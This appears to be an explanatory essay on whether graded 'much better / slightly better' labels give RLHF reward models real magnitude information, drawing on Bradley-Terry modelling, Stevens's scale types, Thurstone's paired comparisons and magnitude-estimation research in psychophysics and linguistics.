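# Do graded preference strength labels give reward models real magnitude information?

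## Reward models, preference strength labels and kinds of scale

A reward model gives an AI answer a single score. Developers train it on human judgments, then use its scores to train a language model or to choose among that model's answers. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made the release of ChatGPT possible and is now one of several stages in turning a raw language model into an assistant.

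An annotator usually reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better answer. On many annotation forms, the annotator also grades how much better it is, with options such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". This grade is a strength label. Some developers have trained reward models to turn strength labels into distances between scores. This raises a measurement question that psychologists argued over long before language models existed: do the distances have a size, so that one gap can be twice another, or do only their direction and order mean anything?

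### From paired choices to scores

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets out the standard recipe. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of an answer into one number, the score. They score both answers to the same prompt and subtract. The result is the reward difference, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 converts it into a probability:

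P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A reward difference of 0 means a 50% chance that the annotator prefers A. A difference of 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%.

Solving the formula for the reward difference gives the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. A probability of 73% means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the reward difference is one unit. Each further unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the starting point.

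Training needs a loss, a number that shrinks as the model's predictions improve. For one judged pair it is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1 and to 0.13 when it leads by 2, and it rises to 1.31 when the rejected answer leads by 1. The training program processes the dataset in batches and, after each one, slightly adjusts the network's weights in the direction that lowers the average loss. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change it.

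This formula requires score differences to add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A must lead C by 2, which means that annotators should prefer A to C 88% of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that scores that reproduce the log-odds exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. People's choices may not meet this condition. Developers fit the Bradley-Terry model regardless, and when the condition fails, the fitted scores can reverse the ranking that annotators would reach on reflection. Even when the condition holds, the scores may measure something other than considered quality, because a consistent habit of favouring concise answers or familiar formats also fits the formula perfectly.

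### Why one choice has a direction and no size

Suppose an annotator prefers A to B. This label is consistent with a true reward difference of 5, where A wins 99% of the time, and with a difference of 0.1, where A wins slightly more than half the time. If the reward model is fit to this pair alone, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the best-fitting difference is infinite.

Repeated comparisons of the same two answers would determine the difference between their rewards. If 73 of 100 annotators chose A, the loss would be lowest at a reward difference of almost exactly 1. But Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that real preference datasets typically hold a single comparison for each pair of answers.

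Reward models trained on such data nevertheless produce finite gaps of different sizes. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, attribute this to the combination of the assumed link between score differences and preference probabilities and the tendency of neural networks to give similar inputs similar scores. Suppose annotators compare ten thousand different pairs in which one answer cites a source and the other does not, and they prefer the sourced answer in 73% of them. A network that gives all these pairs about the same score difference settles on a difference near 1, because a much larger one would greatly increase the loss on the 27% of labels that favor the unsourced answer.

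The learned reward difference then describes a group of pairs, made up of those the network can't tell apart. If half of those ten thousand pairs were near-certain wins at 96% and the other half were 50%, a network that couldn't distinguish the halves would still give every pair a difference of 1.

Kaufmann and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true value of every item, and trained Bradley-Terry models only on simulated annotators' choices between pairs of items. The sizes of the learned gaps between items correlated with the sizes of the true gaps in every setting, including one where the annotators made no errors and the models could learn the sizes only by generalising across pairs. Binary labels therefore give some information about size, but Kaufmann and colleagues describe it as indirect, often weak, and dependent on the model's assumptions being right.

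The most important assumption is about noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that the quality gap between two answers varies randomly around the reward difference, following a logistic distribution with a scale parameter of 1. Setting the scale to 1 is a convention, and it makes log-odds the unit. If annotators had the same underlying opinions but were twice as noisy, every fitted reward difference would be half as large.

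*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves in a general setting that comparisons with logistic noise reveal cardinal information about reward, whereas noiseless comparisons reveal only order. A perfectly consistent annotator therefore reveals less about the size of reward differences than one whose choices vary with logistic noise.

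Skalse and colleagues add that the result depends heavily on unlimited data and on the precise form of the noise. For example, suppose 73% of annotators agree on one pair and 99.9% agree on another. Under logistic noise, the reward gap in the second pair is about seven times the gap in the first. Under bell-curve noise, the kind in Thurstone's law of comparative judgment (an older method of measuring distance by disagreement), the same choices imply a gap about five times as large. Anyone who claims that one gap is seven times another therefore has to justify the logistic curve, and a dataset with one label per pair provides little evidence for it.

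### Graded answers

Strength labels look like a way round all this, because the annotator reports the size directly. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a set of lecture slides, shows a typical form. The annotator sees two answers, A and B, and marks one box:

| Box | What the annotator reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | Answer A is much better |
| 2 | Answer A is better |
| 3 | The answers tie |
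| 4 | Answer B is better |
| 5 | Answer B is much better |

Forms differ in the number of boxes and in whether they allow a tie. For its early Claude models, Anthropic used a form with eight boxes and no tie option, so annotators had to favor one response.

Most developers then discard the grade, keep only which response was preferred, and train on the loss given above. For Llama 2, Meta instead added a margin for stronger preferences to the loss, but it dropped the margin for Llama 3. Lambert reports that no use of the grades has become standard practice.

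The digits in the table are part of the difficulty, because they are easy to treat as amounts. The boxes are labelled with words, and whoever designed the form added the numbers. Nothing the annotator did shows that "much better" is worth twice as much as "better", even though box 5 is two steps from the tie and box 4 is one.

### Four kinds of scale

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, was responding to a British committee that had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, without agreeing, mainly because its members disagreed about what "measurement" means. He proposed sorting scales by how much one can change the numbers without changing what they represent.

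| Scale | Changes that leave its meaning intact | Example | What has meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one swap of numbers | Numbers on football shirts | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Any change that preserves order | Hardness of minerals | Order |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Order, and ratios of differences |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight | All of these, and ratios of the values themselves |

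Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 20 to 25, and this ratio is the same in Fahrenheit, where the steps are 18 and 9 degrees. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, since those temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. The boundary between ordinal and interval scales matters most here, and Stevens offers a quick test for it. If a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes its values, it is not even an interval scale.

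If the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions hold, its scores can be treated as an interval scale. Their zero point is arbitrary and their unit depends on a convention about noise, but neither choice changes the ratio of two reward differences. "Cardinal" here means carrying at least interval information.

Strength labels start out lower, on an ordinal scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* uses a similar example, a survey item on which people rate their agreement from 1 to 7. On the face of it, there is no reason to think the steps from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7 are equal increments of opinion. If they are unequal, an average of the ratings is misleading.

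Suppose two new assistants are each compared with an old one on two prompts. The first is rated "slightly better" on one prompt and "much better" on the other, while the second is rated "better" on both. If we code "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as 1, 2 and 3, both assistants average 2. If we code them as 1, 2 and 10, the first averages 5.5 and the second 2. With 1, 2.9 and 3, the first averages 2 and the second 2.9. All three codings preserve the order of the labels, so we can't tell from the labels alone which assistant improved more.

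### Choice consistency and importance

Even a perfect interval scale can measure the wrong thing. Suppose a shop sells the same coat for $100 at one till and $99 at another, and nearly every customer who sees both prices goes to the cheaper till. If the lower price drops to $20, nearly every customer still goes there. Choice consistency, meaning how reliably people pick the same option when the comparison is repeated, stays close to 100%, while importance, meaning how much it matters to get the better option, rises from $1 to $80.

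A Bradley-Terry model uses only the consistency of people's choices. If one customer in a hundred goes to the wrong till in the first case and one in a thousand in the second, the differences are 4.6 and 6.9 log-odds. Their ratio is 1.5, while the ratio in money is eighty, because the log-odds depend only on how often people make mistakes. Whitfill and Slocum make the same point about AI answers by comparing the removal of an obvious spelling mistake with the correction of dangerous medical advice. Annotators would be nearly unanimous about both.

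Choice consistency is still useful. The Bradley-Terry model defines reward as choice consistency, and someone who wants to predict which answer people will pick needs nothing else. Developers go wrong when they treat the reward as a measure of how much is at stake.

### Where the size of a score matters

The size of the differences between scores does not matter in best-of-N sampling, a common use of reward models in which several answers to one prompt are generated and scored, and the top one is kept. Any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the same answer on top, so the argument that a reward model needs only order is correct for this use.

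In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the size of reward differences matters. The training algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its average reward over many prompts, so a large gain on one prompt can outweigh small losses on others. Suppose an update improves the answer to one prompt by 3 units and worsens the answers to two others by 1 unit each. The total change is +1, so the average reward rises. If the gain had been 1.5 instead of 3, with the order of the answers to each prompt unchanged, the total would be −0.5 and the average would fall. Size also matters within a single prompt when the outcome is uncertain, as in a choice between a reliably mediocre answer and one that is usually good but occasionally terrible. Developers also normally subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, so doubling every score would halve the penalty's relative weight.

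Averaging scores over prompts requires them to be comparable across prompts, but annotators compare only answers to the same prompt. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistical theory, explains that the data determine the scores, up to one common shift, only if the comparisons connect all the items. Preference data form thousands of separate groups, one for each prompt, with no comparisons between them. A reward model links these groups by scoring all answers with a single network, which is why Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the classical theory does not carry over directly.

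A wrong zero point for one group of prompts is harmless in reinforcement learning, because adding 5 to the reward for every answer about tax raises the average reward by the same amount whatever the language model does. A wrong unit does affect training. If annotators are less consistent when judging poems than answers to tax questions, the reward gaps between poems will be smaller for the same difference in quality, and training will give poems too little weight.

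### Four questions for the cases

Any method that turns judgments into reward differences takes a position, openly or by default, on each of the following.

1. Do the labels order the differences correctly? Pairs marked "much better" should have larger gaps than pairs marked "slightly better". This is the weakest requirement, and meeting it already adds something to binary choices. If A is much better than C and only slightly better than B, then B is better than C, although nobody compared them.

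2. Are the steps between labels of known size? Coding the labels as 1, 2 and 3 assumes equal steps. A developer can defend a coding with evidence from outside the labels or estimate the steps from data, in which case the estimate inherits whatever the statistical model assumes about noise.

3. Is the unit shared across annotators and prompts? A cautious annotator may save "much better" for disasters while a colleague uses it every few minutes. The same annotator may also apply it to a small slip in a proof and withhold it from a large difference between two poems.

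4. Is the thing measured consistency or importance? An annotator can mark "significantly better" out of certainty about which answer wins, or because choosing the worse one would do harm. The form rarely specifies which, and two annotators who mark the same box may have meant different things by it.

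## Thurstone's method of measuring distance by disagreement

In the 1920s Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, devised a way to measure the distance between items without asking anyone how much better one is than another. Judges say only which of two items is better, many times for each pair, and the distance is calculated from how often their choices conflict. Thurstone avoided direct questions about degree because, as he explained in *The Measurement of Value*, a later summary of his work, people vary enormously in how freely they use superlatives.

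### From shares of choices to distances

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that someone who compares the same two handwriting specimens several times will not always pick the same one. Thurstone inferred that a judge's impression of a specimen's quality varies from one occasion to the next. The average impression is the specimen's position on the scale, and the standard deviation of the impressions is its spread. In each comparison, the judge forms one impression of each specimen and picks the specimen with the higher one.

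If the impressions follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the share of choices reveals the distance between the averages:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the two positions, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the two spreads. x₁₂ is the share of judgments that favour item 1, converted into standard deviations on the normal curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.5, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The square root is the spread of the difference between the two impressions, and r is the correlation between them. A judge in a generous mood may think better of both specimens, which makes r positive. A very fine specimen may also make its neighbour look worse, which makes r negative.

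In this form the equation has too many unknowns, since every new pair could bring its own correlation. Thurstone therefore set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes that r is zero and that all items have the same spread. The square root then becomes √2 times that spread. With one item's spread as the unit, the equation shrinks to

S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 · x₁₂

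Using the spread of the difference as the unit instead removes the factor of 1.4142, so the distance equals x₁₂. The examples below use this unit. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal spreads without an experimental test.

### A prediction that can fail

Suppose A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time. Under Case V, each gap is 0.5 units, so A leads C by 1 unit and should beat it 84% of the time. A ranking alone predicts only that A beats C more than half the time. If judges instead choose A over C in 70% or 95% of comparisons, the ranking still holds, but no three points on the Case V scale reproduce all three percentages.

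Without this additivity test, Thurstone's claim to an interval scale would be only an assertion. In *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, Thurstone (1929) refused to call a quantitative description a measurement unless it passed the test for every pair, within measurement error.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012), a review of the statistical methods, includes a survey that asked 303 students in Vienna which of six European universities they would rather attend for a semester abroad. If we split the "no preference" answers evenly, 66% preferred London to Paris and 72% preferred Paris to Stockholm. Those gaps are 0.40 and 0.58 units, which together predict that 84% would prefer London to Stockholm. The actual figure was 86%, with a standard error of about 2 points.

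### The seriousness of offences

Thurstone applied the method to moral opinion in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*. He paired each of 19 offences, including vagrancy, smuggling, forgery, kidnapping and homicide, with every other, making 171 pairs. For each pair, 266 students at the University of Chicago underlined the offence they considered more serious, making a guess when the two seemed equal. About 75% underlined forgery when the alternative was bootlegging.

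To place the offences on a scale, Thurstone assumed equal spreads, converted every share into standard deviations and combined the results for each offence. Vagrancy was the least serious, so he put the zero there. All four sex offences ranked above all the property offences. Rape ranked highest, just above homicide, although 56% of the students had chosen homicide in the direct comparison. An offence's position depends on its comparisons with all the others, so the scale can reverse the order of a close pair. Thurstone noted that unreliable data might also explain the discrepancy. If the population were evenly divided, about one sample in twenty would show a majority that large in either direction.

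He then checked the scale by calculating the shares it implied. Seduction stood 0.71 units above forgery, so he calculated that 83% of students should call seduction worse, and 82% did. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Thurstone dropped the assumption of equal spreads for the check and estimated a separate spread for each offence. With equal spreads, a gap of 0.71 implies 76%.

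Most of the misses were small, but some reached 6 or 7 percentage points and a few reached 8 or 9. Thurstone thought this fit was as close as one could expect from 266 people. But the standard error of each share is at most about 3 points, so sampling error alone can't easily explain the largest misses. His scale summarizes the 171 shares fairly well with a few dozen numbers, which is good evidence that its distances are approximately right but weaker evidence that they are exact.

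### What the unit is and what breaks it

The distance between two items depends only on how often judges confuse their order. Two offences are one unit apart if judges put them in the expected order 84% of the time, and the same holds for two drawings or two answers from a language model.

Unequal spreads make the unit of distance inconsistent, because some items become easier to confuse than others at the same distance. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined three handwriting specimens, each 1.5 times as ambiguous as the one before. He placed B above A by one spread of A, and C above B by one spread of B, so the second gap is 1.5 times the first. Yet judges prefer B to A and C to B equally often, in 71% of comparisons, so the gaps would be equal under Case V.

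The additivity test does little to reveal this error. Given two shares of 71%, Case V predicts that C beats A about 87% of the time, while the true figure in Thurstone's example is between 84% and 85%. A survey of a few hundred people would probably be too small to detect the difference. So a set of items can come close to passing the test even when one of its distances is wrong by half.

Other cases of unequal spread are easier to detect. Thurstone described two specimens with the same average, one clear and one ambiguous, and a third worse than both. Judges would split evenly between the first two, but they might prefer the clear one to the third 90 or 95% of the time and the ambiguous one to the third only 70 or 80% of the time, which couldn't happen if the spreads were equal.

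Unanimous choices leave no unit of measurement, because the best-fitting distance is then infinite, as it is for a single vote. Near-unanimous choices give finite but very unstable distances. Among 100 judges, one changed vote adds 0.03 units to the distance when it moves a share from 50% to 51%, but 0.27 when it moves the share from 98% to 99%. In *Scaling the perception of crime severity using Thurstone's method of paired comparisons*, a 1993 thesis from New Zealand, 78 people compared ten crimes, ranging from murder to possession of cannabis, and agreed so often that the ordinary calculation had to be replaced by a method for incomplete data.

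Choices can also run in a circle. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no positions for the items on a line can fit the choices, whatever the items' spreads. This can happen even when every judge is consistent. Suppose a third of the judges rank the items A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

Thurstone knew that pooling different people's judgments was risky. He called it "a weak point in the argument" of the offences study, and elsewhere he made an exception for groups "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Suppose 69% of annotators always want the shorter answer and 31% always want the longer one. If A is shorter than B and B is shorter than C, then 69% will prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. Given the first two results, Case V predicts that 84% will prefer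 A to C, so the additivity test detects the split.

A group with a smooth range of opinions can pass the test, but its unit means something different from a single judge's, because the group's spread includes lasting differences between people as well as each person's wavering over repeated judgments. If the members became more alike while their average opinion of every item stayed the same, all the distances would grow.

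### How far the distances depend on the curve

Replacing the normal curve with the logistic turns Case V into the Bradley-Terry model. The two curves are hard to tell apart in the middle of the range. If A is preferred to B 69% of the time, and B to C 69% of the time, the logistic curve multiplies the odds and predicts that A is preferred to C 83% of the time, while the normal curve predicts 84%. Reliably separating those predictions would take more than ten thousand judgments of A against C. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the two models usually give very similar fits.

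The distances diverge as choices approach unanimity. The next table gives the gap each curve assigns to a share of choices, as a multiple of the gap at 69%.

| Share preferring the better item | Gap under the normal curve | Gap under the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 69% | 1 | 1 |
| 84% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 99% | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 99.9% | 6.2 | 8.6 |

At 99.9% the logistic gap is nearly 40% larger. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) also disputes the view that the choice of curve hardly matters in applications. It finds that two Thurstone models can differ significantly in how well their scores can be estimated from data.

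Stevens, whose classification of scales appears above, objected in principle to assuming a normal curve. *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models* (Adams and Messick, 1957) quotes his complaint that Thurstone's approach was "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales". One can always stretch or squeeze a scale until the impressions of an item form a normal curve, so Stevens thought the equal units came from the assumption and gave no information about the items.

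Thurstone answered that stretching the scale can guarantee normally distributed impressions for only one specimen. The impressions of all the others must also be normal on that same scale, and they may not be. He added that assuming a rectangular curve, in which all impressions within a range are equally common, leads to gross errors in the predicted shares. Adams and Messick agreed that normality has testable consequences and described some of them.

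They also showed that, with many items, the distances can be measured with little dependence on the curve. The only assumption needed is that a larger gap always produces a larger share of choices, by the same rule for every pair. Then if A beats B as often as B beats C, the two gaps are equal, and the gap from A to C is twice the gap from A to B. A researcher with enough closely spaced items can build a scale from such equal steps. Adams and Messick found that this weaker assumption yields the same scale as Case V when Case V holds and the items are suitably spaced.

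Such a ruler would also help decide between the normal and logistic curves. If one item is preferred to another in 99.9% of judgments, the normal curve predicts that about six steps of 69% separate them, and the logistic curve predicts between eight and nine. But the researcher needs many items between the two extremes and many judgments of each neighbouring pair. Without them, the estimated size of a large gap depends mostly on the assumed curve.

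### What a distance means

A distance on Thurstone's scale describes how often particular judges, answering a particular question, would rank one item above another. Changing the question can change the unit. Thurstone recounts a master's thesis by Fred Eggan in which groups of people compared the same nationalities under five different questions, such as which they would rather have as a fellow student and which they would rather have their sister marry. The share of people choosing one nationality over another differed considerably between questions, but the order of the nationalities hardly changed. Thurstone attributed this to the wording, which he thought probably had a large effect on the spreads.

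Cattelan points out that the scale's zero point is arbitrary, so two people can make identical choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. Two excellent answers can therefore be as far apart as two useless ones. Like any measure of choice consistency, the distance also doesn't measure how important the difference between two answers is.

Developers of reward models can rarely run the additivity test on individual answers. With only one judgment per pair, they can't calculate the shares that the test compares.

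## Stevens's magnitude estimation and its conflict with category ratings

Thurstone inferred distances from many choices, but Stevens, the psychologist who classified scales, thought people could report magnitudes directly. In the 1950s he began asking them to assign numbers to what they heard, saw and felt. Other psychologists then spent decades checking whether those numbers could be taken literally, and their results are relevant to any form that asks an annotator how much better one answer is than another.

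### How magnitude estimation works

In magnitude estimation, the experimenter plays a reference tone and gives its loudness a number, say 10. The listener then hears other tones and gives each a number in proportion to how loud it seems. A tone that seems twice as loud gets 20, and one that seems half as loud gets 5. The listener can use any positive number, including a fraction. Some experimenters leave out the reference and let listeners choose their own starting number. Others use a reversed version called magnitude production, in which the experimenter names a ratio, such as "three times as loud", and the listener adjusts a tone to match it.

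Researchers usually pool the answers with a geometric mean, which for two answers is the square root of their product. Say one listener gives two tones 10 and 20, and another gives them 100 and 400. The ordinary averages are 55 and 210, a ratio of 3.8. That is close to the second listener's ratio of 4 only because the second listener uses bigger numbers. The geometric means are about 32 and 89, a ratio of 2.8, which would be the same if the second listener had answered 1 and 4.

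Stevens (1957), in *On the psychophysical law*, proposed that results of this kind follow a power law:

sensation = k · intensity^a

The constant k depends on the units, and the exponent a depends on the kind of sensation. Three measured values show how much the exponent varies.

| Sensation | Exponent | Effect of doubling the stimulus | Stimulus needed to double the sensation |
|---|---|---|---|
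| Brightness of a patch of light in the dark | 0.33 | 1.26 times as bright | About 8 times the light |
| Length of a line | 1 | Twice as long | Twice the length |
| Electric shock through the fingers | 3.5 | About 11 times as strong | About 1.2 times the current |

Doubling a light's intensity multiplies its perceived brightness by 2^0.33, or about 1.26, whether the light starts dim or bright. As Stevens put it, equal ratios between stimuli produce equal ratios between sensations.

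A good fit to this law does not show that people report true ratios. If listeners always reported the square of the ratio they heard, calling a tone four times as loud when it sounded twice as loud, their answers would still follow a power law perfectly, with an exponent twice as large.

Researchers also had people match one sensation to another, for example by adjusting a light until it seemed as bright as a tone was loud. The exponents for the two sensations should predict the match. But Birnbaum (1980), in *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, credits the psychologist Fred Attneave with noticing that the prediction depends only on the ratio of the two exponents, so it would succeed even if every exponent were wrong by the same factor.

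### Two scales that disagree

In a category rating, people assign each stimulus to one of a fixed set of categories, labeled with numbers, such as 1 to 7, or with adjectives. *Ratio scales and category scales for a dozen perceptual continua* (Stevens and Galanter, 1957) compared these ratings with magnitude estimates. For sensations that vary in amount, such as loudness and brightness, a graph of the category ratings against the magnitude estimates rises steeply at first and then flattens.

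In a hypothetical example, a listener gives four tones magnitudes of 10, 20, 40 and 80, and puts the same tones in categories 1, 3, 5 and 7. The tones are in the same order in both sets. The gap between the last two tones is four times the gap between the first two in the magnitudes, but the two gaps are equal in the categories. At most one set can be a linear measure of loudness, and possibly neither is.

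Stevens reported a different pattern for sensations that vary in kind or place, such as pitch and position. The smallest differences in pitch that people could detect were all about the same size on the magnitude scale. The smallest detectable differences in loudness varied in size on that scale, so Thurstone's distances, which depend on how often people confuse two items, would also disagree with magnitude estimates of loudness.

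Birnbaum called the failure of these methods to agree on one scale "the most puzzling and challenging problem in psychophysics", the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. Stevens blamed the category ratings, which he considered biased, and argued that people can't compute differences between sensations. Attneave suspected that the way people use numbers distorts magnitude estimates. If people feel that the step from 1 to 2 is larger than the step from 101 to 102, they will need disproportionately large numbers to express large sensations. Later researchers estimated this distortion, and by their average figure someone who says "seven times" experiences a ratio of about 3.8.

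### One relation or two

Warren Torgerson suggested another explanation in 1961: people perceive only one relation between two stimuli, and they report it whether an experimenter asks for a difference or a ratio. The instructions would change the numbers people use but not the relation they perceive.

Early experiments could not test whether people can judge both ratios and differences, because they compared every stimulus with the same reference. When the reference is fixed, a stimulus with a larger ratio to it also has a larger difference from it, so ratio and difference judgments should produce the same order. To separate them, the experimenter has to vary both stimuli in the pair. Suppose one pair produces sensations of 4 and 1, and another produces 7 and 3. The first pair has the larger ratio (4 versus about 2.3), but the second has the larger difference (4 versus 3). Someone who can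 judge both should therefore rank the first pair higher when asked about ratios and the second higher when asked about differences.

Birnbaum reanalysed nine experiments that varied both members in this way. He and Clairice Veit had proposed that people subtract whether they are asked for differences or ratios. In their theory, people's difference ratings are roughly proportional to the gap, while their ratio judgments grow roughly exponentially with it. If they call a gap of one unit "twice", they call two units "four times" and three units "eight times". The logarithm of the ratio judgments should then rise in a straight line with the difference ratings.

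The rival theory was that people use both relations and distort numbers in the way Attneave proposed. If so, the averages for each stimulus should follow a curve. In all nine experiments, the averages fell below the predicted curve and closer to the straight line.

Birnbaum acknowledged that he was defending a finding of no difference, and that no experiment can exclude a very small difference. The test separates the theories well for the range of distortion that earlier studies supported, but they would be hard to tell apart if the distortion were much stronger.

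Taking logarithms turns every ratio into a difference, so a scale on which people judge ratios can always be rewritten as one on which they judge differences. An unchanged order therefore doesn't show that the one relation is subtraction. Birnbaum argues for subtraction because it gives the same scale values under both instructions with simple response rules.

Later results mostly favour Torgerson, with exceptions. *On the ability to directly evaluate sensory ratios* (Masin, 2013) found that people told to judge ratios of brightness judged differences instead, and that they couldn't evaluate ratios of length either. But *Tests of the abilities to judge ratios of extensive and intensive sensory magnitudes* (Masin, Brancaccio and Tomassetti, 2019) found that a ratio model fitted judgments of length accurately but judgments of heaviness and brightness badly. The way people lift weights may affect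 how they judge heaviness. *Judgments of differences and ratios of subjective heaviness* (Masin and Brancaccio) found that people who lifted two weights with one hand judged differences, whereas people who used both hands judged ratios.

### The other stimuli in the set

Whichever relation people judge, their answers also depend on what else they have seen. The American psychologist Allen Parducci explained category ratings as a compromise between a stimulus's position in the range from the smallest to the largest in the set and its rank within the set.

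If a square's size is exactly halfway between the smallest and largest in an experiment, and most of the other squares are small, it may exceed 80% of them. Giving equal weight to its position between the extremes (50%) and its rank (80%) puts it 65% of the way up the scale, or at 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. If most of the others are large and it exceeds only 20% of them, it falls to 3.1, even though the square and the two extremes are the same.

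Magnitude estimates have a similar weakness. The British psychologist E. C. Poulton argued that the exponents in Stevens's law depend partly on the range of stimuli the experimenter chose. People may spread their answers over about the same range of numbers whatever they are shown. If they use 1 to 10 when the most intense light is 100 times as intense as the least, the exponent is 0.5, but if they use the same numbers when it is 10,000 times as intense, the exponent is 0.25.

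Some researchers hoped to avoid context effects by dropping the reference stimulus and asking people to judge the absolute size of each sensation. Foley, Cross and O'Reilly tested this with triangles whose areas ranged from 1.5 to 3,072 square centimetres. Each of four groups first judged a different part of the range, in which the largest triangle was always 16 times the size of the smallest, and then judged the rest. Context still affected their judgments.

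### Whether the numbers behave as numbers

Stevens and his followers rarely tested the assumption that "twice" means twice. In 1996 the mathematical psychologist Louis Narens derived two conditions that such a test could use.

The first condition is commutativity. If a listener doubles the loudness of a tone and then triples the result, the final tone should be the same as if they had tripled first and then doubled. The second condition is multiplicativity, which requires both sequences to match a single adjustment to "six times as loud". In Narens's theory, commutativity, along with some technical conditions, means that a ratio scale of loudness exists. A researcher can take the listener's numbers at face value only if multiplicativity also holds.

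Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) ran the test on ten listeners, including themselves. Each listener adjusted half-second tones to be two, three, five, six or seven times as loud as a reference, usually at 40 or 55 decibels. The listeners also tripled the loudness of tones they had earlier doubled, and doubled the loudness of tones they had tripled. The trials came in random order, and each listener made every kind of adjustment 15 times.

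Commutativity held in 17 of 19 tests, but multiplicativity failed in 16 of those 17. One typical listener, starting from 40 decibels, reached 86.5 decibels by doubling and then tripling the loudness, and 86.9 by tripling and then doubling, but only 81.9 when asked to make the sound six times as loud in one step. For the seven listeners with the most comparable data, the two-step setting was on average about 5 decibels higher than the one-step setting, roughly five times the smallest difference a listener can detect. It was also 3.5 to 4 decibels higher than the setting for "seven times as loud".

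A bias in each adjustment could have produced this discrepancy, since the two-step route would include it twice. Ellermeier and Faulhammer therefore had two listeners first match the reference and then make the result six times as loud, so that both routes took two steps, but the discrepancy remained. They also report a parallel study of brightness by Matthias Peißner, in which commutativity held for 8 of 11 people and multiplicativity failed for 9 of the 10 tested for it.

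This result means that people's numbers can't be corrected simply by raising them to a fixed power, as Attneave's successors did. Raising numbers to a fixed power preserves multiplication (the square root of 2 times the square root of 3 is the square root of 6), so the listeners would have passed the test if their numbers were distorted only in that way.

A listener could also pass the commutativity test without judging ratios. If they take "twice" to mean adding one amount of loudness and "three times" to mean adding a larger amount, they will reach the same loudness in either order. So the results are compatible with Torgerson's view that people asked for ratios work with differences. Narens (2006) still described people's failure to distinguish ratios from differences as puzzling, and offered a mathematical explanation.

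### From tones to sentences

The acceptability of a sentence is a closer parallel to the quality of an AI answer than the loudness of a tone is, because acceptability has no physical counterpart that an experimenter can measure. Linguists test theories of grammar by asking native speakers how natural a sentence sounds. In 1996 Ellen Bard, Dan Robertson and Antonella Sorace proposed using magnitude estimation for this work. They argued that yes-or-no answers and fixed scales lose information that speakers could give and that linguistic theories need. In a typical experiment, a speaker gives a slightly odd reference sentence a number, such as 25, and then gives 50 to any sentence that seems twice as acceptable.

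In *On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability*, Weskott and Fanselow tested the claim about information with German sentences. German allows the object before the subject, so a clause can mention the sheik first even when it says that the president received him. Out of context, most speakers find this order less natural. In the first two experiments, students judged such sentences twice, two weeks apart. In one session they judged each sentence acceptable or unacceptable, and in the other they judged the same sentences either on a 7-point scale or by magnitude estimation.

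Weskott and Fanselow then calculated what share of the variation in the average ratings came from word order. This share is higher when a method's ratings reflect word order more and unrelated noise less.

| Experiment | Yes or no | 7-point scale | Magnitude estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct object moved first | 95–98% | 95–98% | 95–98% |
| 2. Indirect object moved first | 83% in one group, 91–96% in the other | 91–96% | 91–96% |
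| 3. Three word orders, averaged by participant | Not tested | 79% | 54% |

Magnitude estimation never did clearly better than the 7-point scale. In the third experiment, 24 students used both methods. Magnitude estimation did worse when the analysis compared participants, but the two methods were almost identical when the analysis compared sentences. Letting participants choose any number seems to have added differences between them that had nothing to do with grammar.

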